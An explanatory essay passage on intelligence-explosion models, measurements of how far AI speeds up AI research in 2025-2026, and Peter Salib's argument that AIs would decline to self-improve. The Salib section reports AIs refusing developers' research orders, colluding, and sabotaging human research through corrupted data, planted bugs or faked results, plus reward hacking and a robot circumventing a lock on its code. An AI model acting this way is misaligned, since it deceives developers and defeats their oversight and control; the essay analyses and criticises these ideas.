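Suppose the first four rounds of improvement take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each round doubles capability. If the halving continued forever, capability would become infinite after 24 months. If no round can take less than a month, the system has finished only five rounds by then and is 32 times as capable as at the start. But it now completes 12 rounds a year, so its capability doubles 12 times, or grows 4,096-fold, each year. With a minimum of three months, growth would settle at 16-fold a year, and with a minimum of a year it would be only twofold.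 The minimum could therefore determine whether people can keep up, unless larger gains in each round make up for longer rounds.

Tom Davidson considered training time more than a year before Ord's paper. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, he points out that developers can use a doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. On his central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Developers can use a sixth doubling to halve the training run, so progress still accelerates, though a little more slowly.

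The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. In Davidson's simulation, which starts with a 100-day training run, software goes to infinity in about 16 months instead of 5. He thinks an explosion within 10 months is unlikely unless runs are much shorter by then or developers find large improvements that need no retraining.

This concerns a different question from Ord's. Training time doesn't stop progress from accelerating as long as training runs keep getting shorter, and Ord agrees that shrinking generation times would speed up growth. Davidson's simulation reaches infinity only because the AI in it retrains continuously, with no separate rounds or minimum training time. He says that real systems would reach some other limit first.

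Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty. Using estimates of λ and β from past software progress, they start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. But the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and large training runs can now take three months or more. Some improvements, such as making an existing model cheaper to run, need no new training run, but those that do can't speed up research until the run is over. Chan and colleagues recognise that long training runs might limit progress, and suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but they don't know how far this can go.

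*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the feedback can grow.

### Explosive growth in the economists' models

Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) also considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors. If the systems could do this indefinitely, and by enough each time, generation times would fall towards zero and growth would reach a singularity. As Ord notes, Eth and Davidson don't claim that anyone could make an endless series of such improvements in practice.

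Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to the rest of the economy. Research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

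If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth in such a model no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. The feedback loops remain, and they could still make growth accelerate for years before the minimum mattered. Ord disagrees with the economists mainly about what accelerating growth leads to. In their equation, any growth faster than exponential must end in an asymptote, but Ord shows that this isn't true of all equations, even when improvement is continuous. If the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A*, growth overtakes every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular advocate of the singularity, preferred this formula because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

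Few formulas for continuous improvement give super-exponential growth that never reaches an asymptote, so Ord regards them as little more than a curiosity. But if each generation takes at least some minimum time, all super-exponential growth is of this kind.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would begin with the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI did more of the work, the rounds would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once the rounds were as short as they could be, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually it would level off as capability approached a ceiling. The second exponential phase depends on each round improving capability by the same proportion, which Ord assumes for simplicity.

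A standard equation for levelling off is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is 1 per cent of *K*, the second term slows growth by only 1 per cent, so the curve looks exponential. At 90 per cent of *K*, it slows growth by 90 per cent.

Several things could limit how capable a self-improving AI becomes. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Resources are limited, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks may never come close to the best possible algorithm. Training data lacks a great deal that people know but can't put into words. The first self-improving AI may also have a flaw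 that stops it long before it reaches any of these limits.

Ord concludes from this variety that an intelligence explosion might stop well short of the all-knowing or perfectly rational mind people often picture at its end, and that two explosions might stop at different levels. A ceiling prevents Vinge's event only if it lies near the human level, and Ord doesn't say how high any of the ceilings is, so they help a sceptic no more than Thorstad's physical limits do.

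### Infinite scores without infinite minds

The choice of measure causes a separate problem, because some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that succeeds at 99 per cent of its tasks fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that succeeds at 99.9 per cent fails about once in 1,000. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at those tasks, the time between failures becomes infinite.

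Ord gives the same warning about a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon from the research organisation METR. This is roughly the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete in half its attempts. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kind of tasks METR tests, but the system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work. Another system might also do the same tasks with far less computing power.

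He compares these cases with a mistake in the early study of black holes. The first mathematical description had a singularity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that the singularity came from their choice of coordinates. An infinite time between failures likewise comes from the choice of scale.

Other differences between scales matter less than they did in the dispute over chess ratings. When a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, so a test for singular growth gives the same result on an ordinary scale as on a logarithmic one.

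### How much of the forecast the argument removes

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. Most modellers think their equations fit for a while and then break down. In an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, a theorist, Aaron, wrote that very few people expect a true mathematical singularity. A commenter replied that many do expect rapid acceleration until solar energy or raw materials run short.

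The argument most weakens forecasts that depend on the last stretch of a hyperbola. In Bostrom's model, for example, an endless series of rounds would have to fit into the roughly three days between thousandfold growth and infinity. A few rounds with large gains could produce the thousandfold growth itself, so the argument does less to rule that out. Good's explosion and Vinge's event need machines far more intelligent than people, but they don't need growth to become infinite.

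The argument also makes it harder to tell what kind of growth is under way. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, the standard equation would suggest a hyperbola. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times as large after a year, but the growth would never produce an asymptote. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens later. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, since a falling doubling time can't show whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter.

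Ord's warning about speed doesn't depend on a singularity or on accelerating growth. If AI made research ten times as fast but left the growth curve otherwise unchanged, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

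## How far AI speeds up AI research: the measurements of 2025 and 2026

Ord's theorem concerns where a feedback loop between AI and AI research could lead. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much AI speeds up research, which several groups tried to measure in 2025 and 2026.

According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI developers said in August that the singularity had arrived, meaning that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. Many older technologies also meet that definition. Computer chips, for example, have long run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Good's intelligence explosion also requires AI's contribution to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

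### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stayed fixed. If it would, they call the acceleration self-sustaining. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.)

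Their test follows an improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms} > 1$$

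The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms become twice as efficient when developers need half as much compute to train an equally good model. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. Research effort, which includes staff and compute for experiments, has also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. At that return, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at a steady pace.

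Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among past models, doubling the training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, or about 15 per cent more effort per point.

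Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure by comparing two of Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before studies had shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48 per cent, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips. The engineers would have to be more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

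They think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so doubling engineers' output doesn't double the pace of research.

Other inputs move the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, covering every stage of development, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent exceeds it. Another estimate, for the largest training runs, has efficiency rising only 2.5-fold a year, which puts the threshold at about 18 per cent.

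The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, the return was about 19 per cent for each of those eight. Nobody has shown that the gain came so late, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

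### Fast progress from other causes

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences proposes a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It works like the reproduction number of a disease, which tells epidemiologists whether each infection leads to more than one further infection:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 20 per cent, half of that gain is lost, and further progress becomes 8 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 10/8, or 1.25, and the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If three quarters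 of the gain is lost, the number is about 0.6 and the effects fade.

The threshold depends on the balance between feedback and difficulty, not on a particular level of intelligence. In Burtsev's simplest model, money and compute speed up the whole process without changing that balance, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, breaks recent growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute about tenfold a year. Spending could keep growing for as long as investors were willing to pay, even if AI did no research.

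Observers could also make the opposite mistake and take a self-sustaining process for ordinary progress, because just above the threshold improvements reinforce one another very slowly. Companies also learn from one another. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined number is 1.1, so together they can sustain a process that neither could sustain alone. Burtsev describes how people might measure these quantities, but his own scenarios use illustrative values, so nobody yet knows whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

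### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that this rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, puts it above 90 per cent by November. A company could reach 90 per cent without doing research any faster.

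Anthropic also says that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and testing. If coding then took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work, which would support only twice as much code. Since output rose eightfold, either the other work limits output less than this assumes or much of the extra code adds little. Thomas Kwa of METR started a discussion of this on LessWrong, and noted that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One participant favoured the second explanation, saying that his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

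In a broader measure, Anthropic grades research work by how much of it AI does, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4, Claude "leads" and people supervise only at a high level. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

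That is a steep rise for six months, but automating 26 per cent of the work would speed up research only modestly. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. This arithmetic, which underlies Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks, should reassure sceptics because it explains why a lot of automation may have had only a modest effect so far. It should also worry them, because it implies that most of the effect arrives when the last human tasks are automated. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each step towards full automation brings a larger speed-up than the one before, which gives companies a growing incentive to take it. Anthropic reports that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input.

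A company might also automate every task in one line of research, closing the loop there, while people stayed involved in most of the others. Its average share of automated tasks would barely rise.

OpenAI counts labour instead. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. In July, it had said that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures measure research inputs, not results, and the share of compute may still be small if it started out tiny. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, though the tasks can take them days.

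METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its survey of staff on how much AI helps them gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation comes from a later survey of Anthropic's staff, so it deserves similar caution.

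The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from outside the companies. METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026 and cited by Pistillo and colleagues, found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's work on research was probably contributing. That same month, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

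A doubled pace is a large change, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI tools make no difference to research. But "contributing" allows for other causes, and AI is strongest at well-specified tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration would also require the next doubling to come sooner, and one doubling does not mean that it will.

### Whether more AI researchers help when compute is scarce

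AI could do almost all of a researcher's work and still lack enough computers to test its ideas. By one estimate, experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. If a company has ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher can run a tenth as many experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but people disagree about how much that would help.

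Whitfill and Wu, whose theoretical result came up earlier, also tried to measure how readily companies substitute between labour and compute when their relative prices change. If companies do this readily, a larger AI workforce can make up for a shortage of chips. Otherwise, extra workers soon add little.

If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, but if small experiments remain informative, the data don't rule one out. Nobody knows which assumption is right, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

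Chan and colleagues observe that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve the method. But some evidence suggests that small experiments miss a lot. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that the algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would stop helping once the supply of compute stopped growing.

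This may reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected more compute every year, so they had good reason to develop algorithms that work best with a lot of it. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips might find different algorithms, so the historical record could overstate the bottleneck it would face.

METR also tested what happens when people spend more on AI labour. It set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training human programmers had already worked hard to make faster. Interviews with those programmers suggested that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares them to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit they can reach. This result comes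 from a single run, and a better agent or a different problem might give another, but it is a clear example of the diminishing returns that Thorstad expects.

AI research may also accelerate in spurts, with AI speeding up one part of the process until another part holds it back. The acceleration would then stop unless AI could improve that other part too.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as algorithms and mathematics, without AI getting much better at work that requires judgement or long experience of the world. A kind of intelligence explosion would then occur inside the laboratories while much of the economy changed slowly. The singularity Vinge described would require the gains to spread, which could happen if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new things as efficiently as people do.

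Better AI brings in revenue that companies can use to buy more chips. But factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition had stopped some American projects by 2026. This feedback loop is much slower than one through software alone.

### What researchers themselves expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold it back, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves, and what governments should do about the risks.

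Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so many who took the risk seriously also saw obstacles. Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a machine can produce any number of ideas.

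Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. People at the companies said they had watched progress first-hand and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some interviewees added that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and one said that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. These explanations are all plausible, so it is hard to treat either group as neutral experts.

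The numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through publications and workshops on related subjects, and recruited others through personal contacts. They also told interviewees that an intelligence explosion meant "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which is weaker than the accelerating growth that most models of an explosion describe. Someone could accept an explosion in that sense and still agree with much of what Thorstad says.

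The interviews also took place before most of the measurements in this section. Several interviewees expected AI to progress from software tasks of an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers on some optimisation problems even when the humans had 40 hours. These problems have clear scores and are much narrower than a research project, but some interviewees had said that this kind of milestone would change their minds.

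### The case that sceptics are being overtaken

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, make this case most fully in their September 2026 paper. In 2023, the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds, but they now complete some that take experts hours or days. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

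AI also seems to be improving at the choices that many interviewees thought would be hardest to automate. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models chose better than the humans about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Choosing a good next step falls far short of choosing a good research programme, but these results weaken the claim that AI can only carry out other people's ideas.

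Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands. To show that this would matter, they argue that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is probably true, since chips would sit idle. But it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed progress up by as much, because they would have to wait for chips.

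Chan and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, say that the threshold for an explosion has not yet been reached but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They put more weight on the trend than Cunningham and colleagues do, partly because they think governments would have to prepare before an explosion began. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on several possible obstacles, including tasks that may prove hard to automate and the time training takes. Another possible obstacle is that new text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts instead, but this works best where they can quickly check the results.

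In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is not directly comparable with those in the study, because an AI that could build its successor might do so no faster than people can.

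In his 2024 paper, Thorstad fairly complained that defenders of the singularity relied on a few analogies and a history of computer chips. They now have direct evidence that AI helps to build better AI and that its contribution is growing. This answers part of his complaint, but not the part about whether growth would continue through several factors of ten. Genewein and colleagues note that explosive growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve long before a singularity, and that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research. If it happens soon, the 2026 measurements will have been taken during the steep part of such a curve.

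Better data could narrow the range considerably, and the companies already have most of it. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, since the lack of these figures is the main reason the 15 per cent threshold is so uncertain. To study the compute bottleneck cheaply, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

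## Peter Salib's argument that an AI would decline to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. He therefore doubts an assumption behind estimates of how far AI can speed up AI research, that an AI will do whatever research it can. His argument is a detailed case for disinclination, one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters.

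Most earlier writers expected an AI to improve itself. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that any goal-seeking system will tend to do so unless something counteracts the tendency. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, is a robot that plays chess. A more efficient algorithm would let it play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for one. If its designers lock it out of its own code, it will treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a second machine to do the calculations it is unwilling to do. Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves.

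In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. One such aim is greater intelligence. Another is keeping the same final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later.

These two aims can conflict. Omohundro noticed that a subtle change to a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its existence. He concluded that the system would study itself carefully before making changes. Bostrom listed cases in which an agent might not want more intelligence, for example because it would take too many resources. A sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. But Bostrom thought an agent with nearly unlimited goals would value intelligence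 very highly if it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and shaping the future alone. Salib thinks that even an agent in that position might have reason to stop improving itself.

### The AI's own alignment problem

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) starts from the standard argument that superhuman AI would endanger people. The premises of that argument are that a system can combine any level of ability with any goal, that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to seek power and resources, and that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard. None of these premises depends on who the maker is, so if they give people reason to fear building something more capable than themselves, they give an AI the same reason. Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that the AI act as if it had such attitudes.

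Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, because that contains steel too, and resists when its maker tries to switch it off.

An AI could try to give its successor the same goal by copying its own objective function, the formula that scored its performance in training, but this wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If the formula rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor would be a stronger competitor for the same steel. Linking both systems to a single shared score would end that competition, but it wouldn't guarantee that the successor cares about the score.

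Training can teach a system to pursue a goal that only coincided with reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib's paper-clip maker might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The successor would make more paper clips but would be a disaster by the standards of the system that built it.

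An AI can't easily avoid this problem by copying its real goals, because training leaves them spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that alignment is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for humans.

Alan Rozenshtein, also a law professor, raised with Salib the possibility that an AI could avoid the problem by improving itself instead of building a successor, in a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024). Salib answered that if a system adds parameters to its own model and trains further, the extra training can change its goals just as training a new model can. In the paper he sets aside whether the result would be the same individual, because what matters to the AI when it decides is whether its goals will survive. Bostrom had already suggested that for software, which can copy itself and switch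 bodies, keeping its goals may be a large part of what survival means.

The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used formal models to reach a similar conclusion. According to Salib, those models assume that an AI can improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve alignment. Salib's argument requires neither assumption, but it requires alignment to remain unsolved long enough to matter.

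### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would decline to improve itself depends on when it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. An AI that sees the danger before it can improve itself will wait until it can also align the result. If it learns to improve itself first, it will keep doing so until it notices the danger. An AI that can already align the improved system has no reason to wait.

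Salib argues that an AI would find it easier to see the danger of improving itself than to make the improvement or align the result. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. That is nearly all it needs to see the danger, whereas improvement also takes expertise in machine learning. The ability to align AI should come last, because most ways of making a more capable AI don't make an aligned one. Human abilities follow the same order, since most people can understand the danger shown in *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

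He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". In 2024 he noted that GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not yet very good at AI research. Claude has since come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, so AI seems to be gaining the first two abilities in the order he expected.

The order matters less if AI without goals of its own can improve AI. Salib accepts that people might do the research with narrow systems that are unaware of their own situation. He calls this a serious danger but says it is not self-improvement in his sense. It is reasonable to limit his thesis this way, but Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that design better machines, whether or not they have goals of their own.

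The pause would also end when the AI solved alignment, because it could then keep its successors faithful to its own goals. If those goals conflicted with ours, the intelligence explosion would go ahead in the form people most fear. Salib hopes that people would find a solution first, since they and the AI would have similar ability and face problems of similar difficulty. He admitted in the interview that an AI only slightly cleverer than we are might be quicker, and that there are "no guarantees". He claims that immediate self-improvement should not be the default expectation.

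### When the gamble is worth taking

An AI doesn't need certainty about its successor's goals. It needs the gamble to be better than the alternative. Let *S* be the value of staying as it is, *F* the value of a faithful successor and *D* the value of one whose goals have drifted, all judged by the AI's present goals. If *p* is the chance that the successor is faithful, improvement is worthwhile when

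$$pF + (1-p)D > S$$

Suppose the AI values staying unchanged at 40, a faithful successor at 100 and a drifted one at 0. It should improve itself only if the chance of a faithful successor is above 40 per cent. If rivals will improve themselves whatever it does, and staying unchanged is therefore worth only 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The AI should then improve itself even if the chance of a drifted successor is almost 90 per cent.

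The other values matter too:

| Situation | *S* | *F* | *D* | Chance of faithfulness needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 40 | 100 | 0 | 40% |
| Rivals improve anyway | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| A drifted successor still does some of what the AI wants | 40 | 100 | 20 | 25% |
| A drifted successor works against the AI's goals | 40 | 100 | −100 | 70% |
| The AI can safely wait until it has solved alignment | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

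These numbers are invented, but they show what Salib's argument depends on. The last row is closest to the situation he has in mind, in which an AI gives up little by waiting. That requires an AI that is secure and in no hurry, and real AI systems are neither. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He offers this as an extra reason for AIs to hold back human research, but it also gives an AI less reason to wait. A model that expects its developer to retire it within a year has little to lose by taking a chance on a successor that might share some of its goals.

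Stanisław Lem's fictional computer Golem XIV considers a gamble of this kind when it weighs the risk of its own ascent.

### Faster chips, more copies and simpler goals

Critics of Salib's argument point out that some improvements hardly affect an AI's goals. The clearest example is running the same program on faster chips. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe for the AI, but replies that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. He also borrows Bostrom's example of a human brain emulated on a computer at enormous speed. Such a mind would struggle to deal with a world that seemed very slow, and its priorities might change.

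Neither reply is very strong. AI companies are already buying faster chips as quickly as they can, so the AI wouldn't have to build or hide anything. And a faster mind may well behave differently while keeping the same final goals.

An AI could also copy itself, since an exact copy has the same goals. Salib answers that these goals will often refer to the system itself. An AI that wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends would have to compete with its copies. He expects most goals to be like this, because developers mostly reward a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act against the goals of their members. An AI could reduce both risks by making copies that last for one task and can't copy themselves. These would still give it a large workforce, which can be enough for explosive growth in the economists'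 models. A good deal of acceleration might therefore come from changes that an AI would have little reason to avoid, even if Salib's argument is right.

The risks of small changes accumulate, however. If each change has an independent 1 per cent chance of altering the AI's goals, the probability that the goals survive a hundred changes is about 37 per cent, which is below the threshold in the basic case. A backup helps only if something detects the drift in time, and by then the altered system would have a reason to protect its new goals.

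Another objection is that simple goals are easier to pass on than complicated ones. An AI that wants only paper clips might be able to check a successor's goals, while one that cares about human welfare in all its detail could not be sure. Salib's argument would then restrain the AIs we would like to see improve but not the dangerous ones. His account of training suggests a partial answer: today's methods don't give an AI a goal as a short formula, so even the paper-clip maker may value something messier that it can't read off its own parameters. But Salib says this applies to current machine learning, not to every possible AI. A system that could write down its goals and build a successor on a more transparent design would have much less to fear.

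### Orders from developers

Salib's argument is weakest against the possibility that people will tell AIs to improve themselves. In the interview he said the leading laboratories were building systems to help them improve AI. He also says in the paper that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past the human level themselves. An AI's reluctance would prevent an intelligence explosion only if the AI could refuse and the developer couldn't replace it with one that agreed.

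Salib answers that AIs might act together to resist self-improvement. People find it hard to stop an arms race because no country or company trusts the others to stop. AIs might do better because they could show one another their code, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be only a few AIs at first. Salib suggests that they could also hold back human researchers by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or faking results that lead to dead ends.

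This might work, but it would require AIs to deceive their developers and control the direction of a major industry. That would already be a loss of human control over AI, so it would offer little comfort to anyone who fears an intelligence explosion because it might lead to such a loss.

Salib's argument also faces a selection effect. It applies to an AI that judges the future by its present goals, and not every agent does. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't especially like children, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. An AI that similarly didn't mind its values changing, or didn't care what its successors wanted, would have no reason to hold back. If nine out of ten systems decline to improve themselves and the tenth doesn't, the tenth becomes the most capable. Developers would strengthen this effect by retraining or dropping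 models that refused to do research. Salib again replies that the cautious systems could act together to prevent people from building reckless ones, so his argument relies on collective resistance more than his title suggests.

### An AI satisfied with its own reward

Salib says in the interview that a system given further training might learn to hack the software that records its reward and set the reward as high as it likes. He treats this as another way a successor could go wrong. Other writers have seen it as a separate reason why a very capable AI might do very little.

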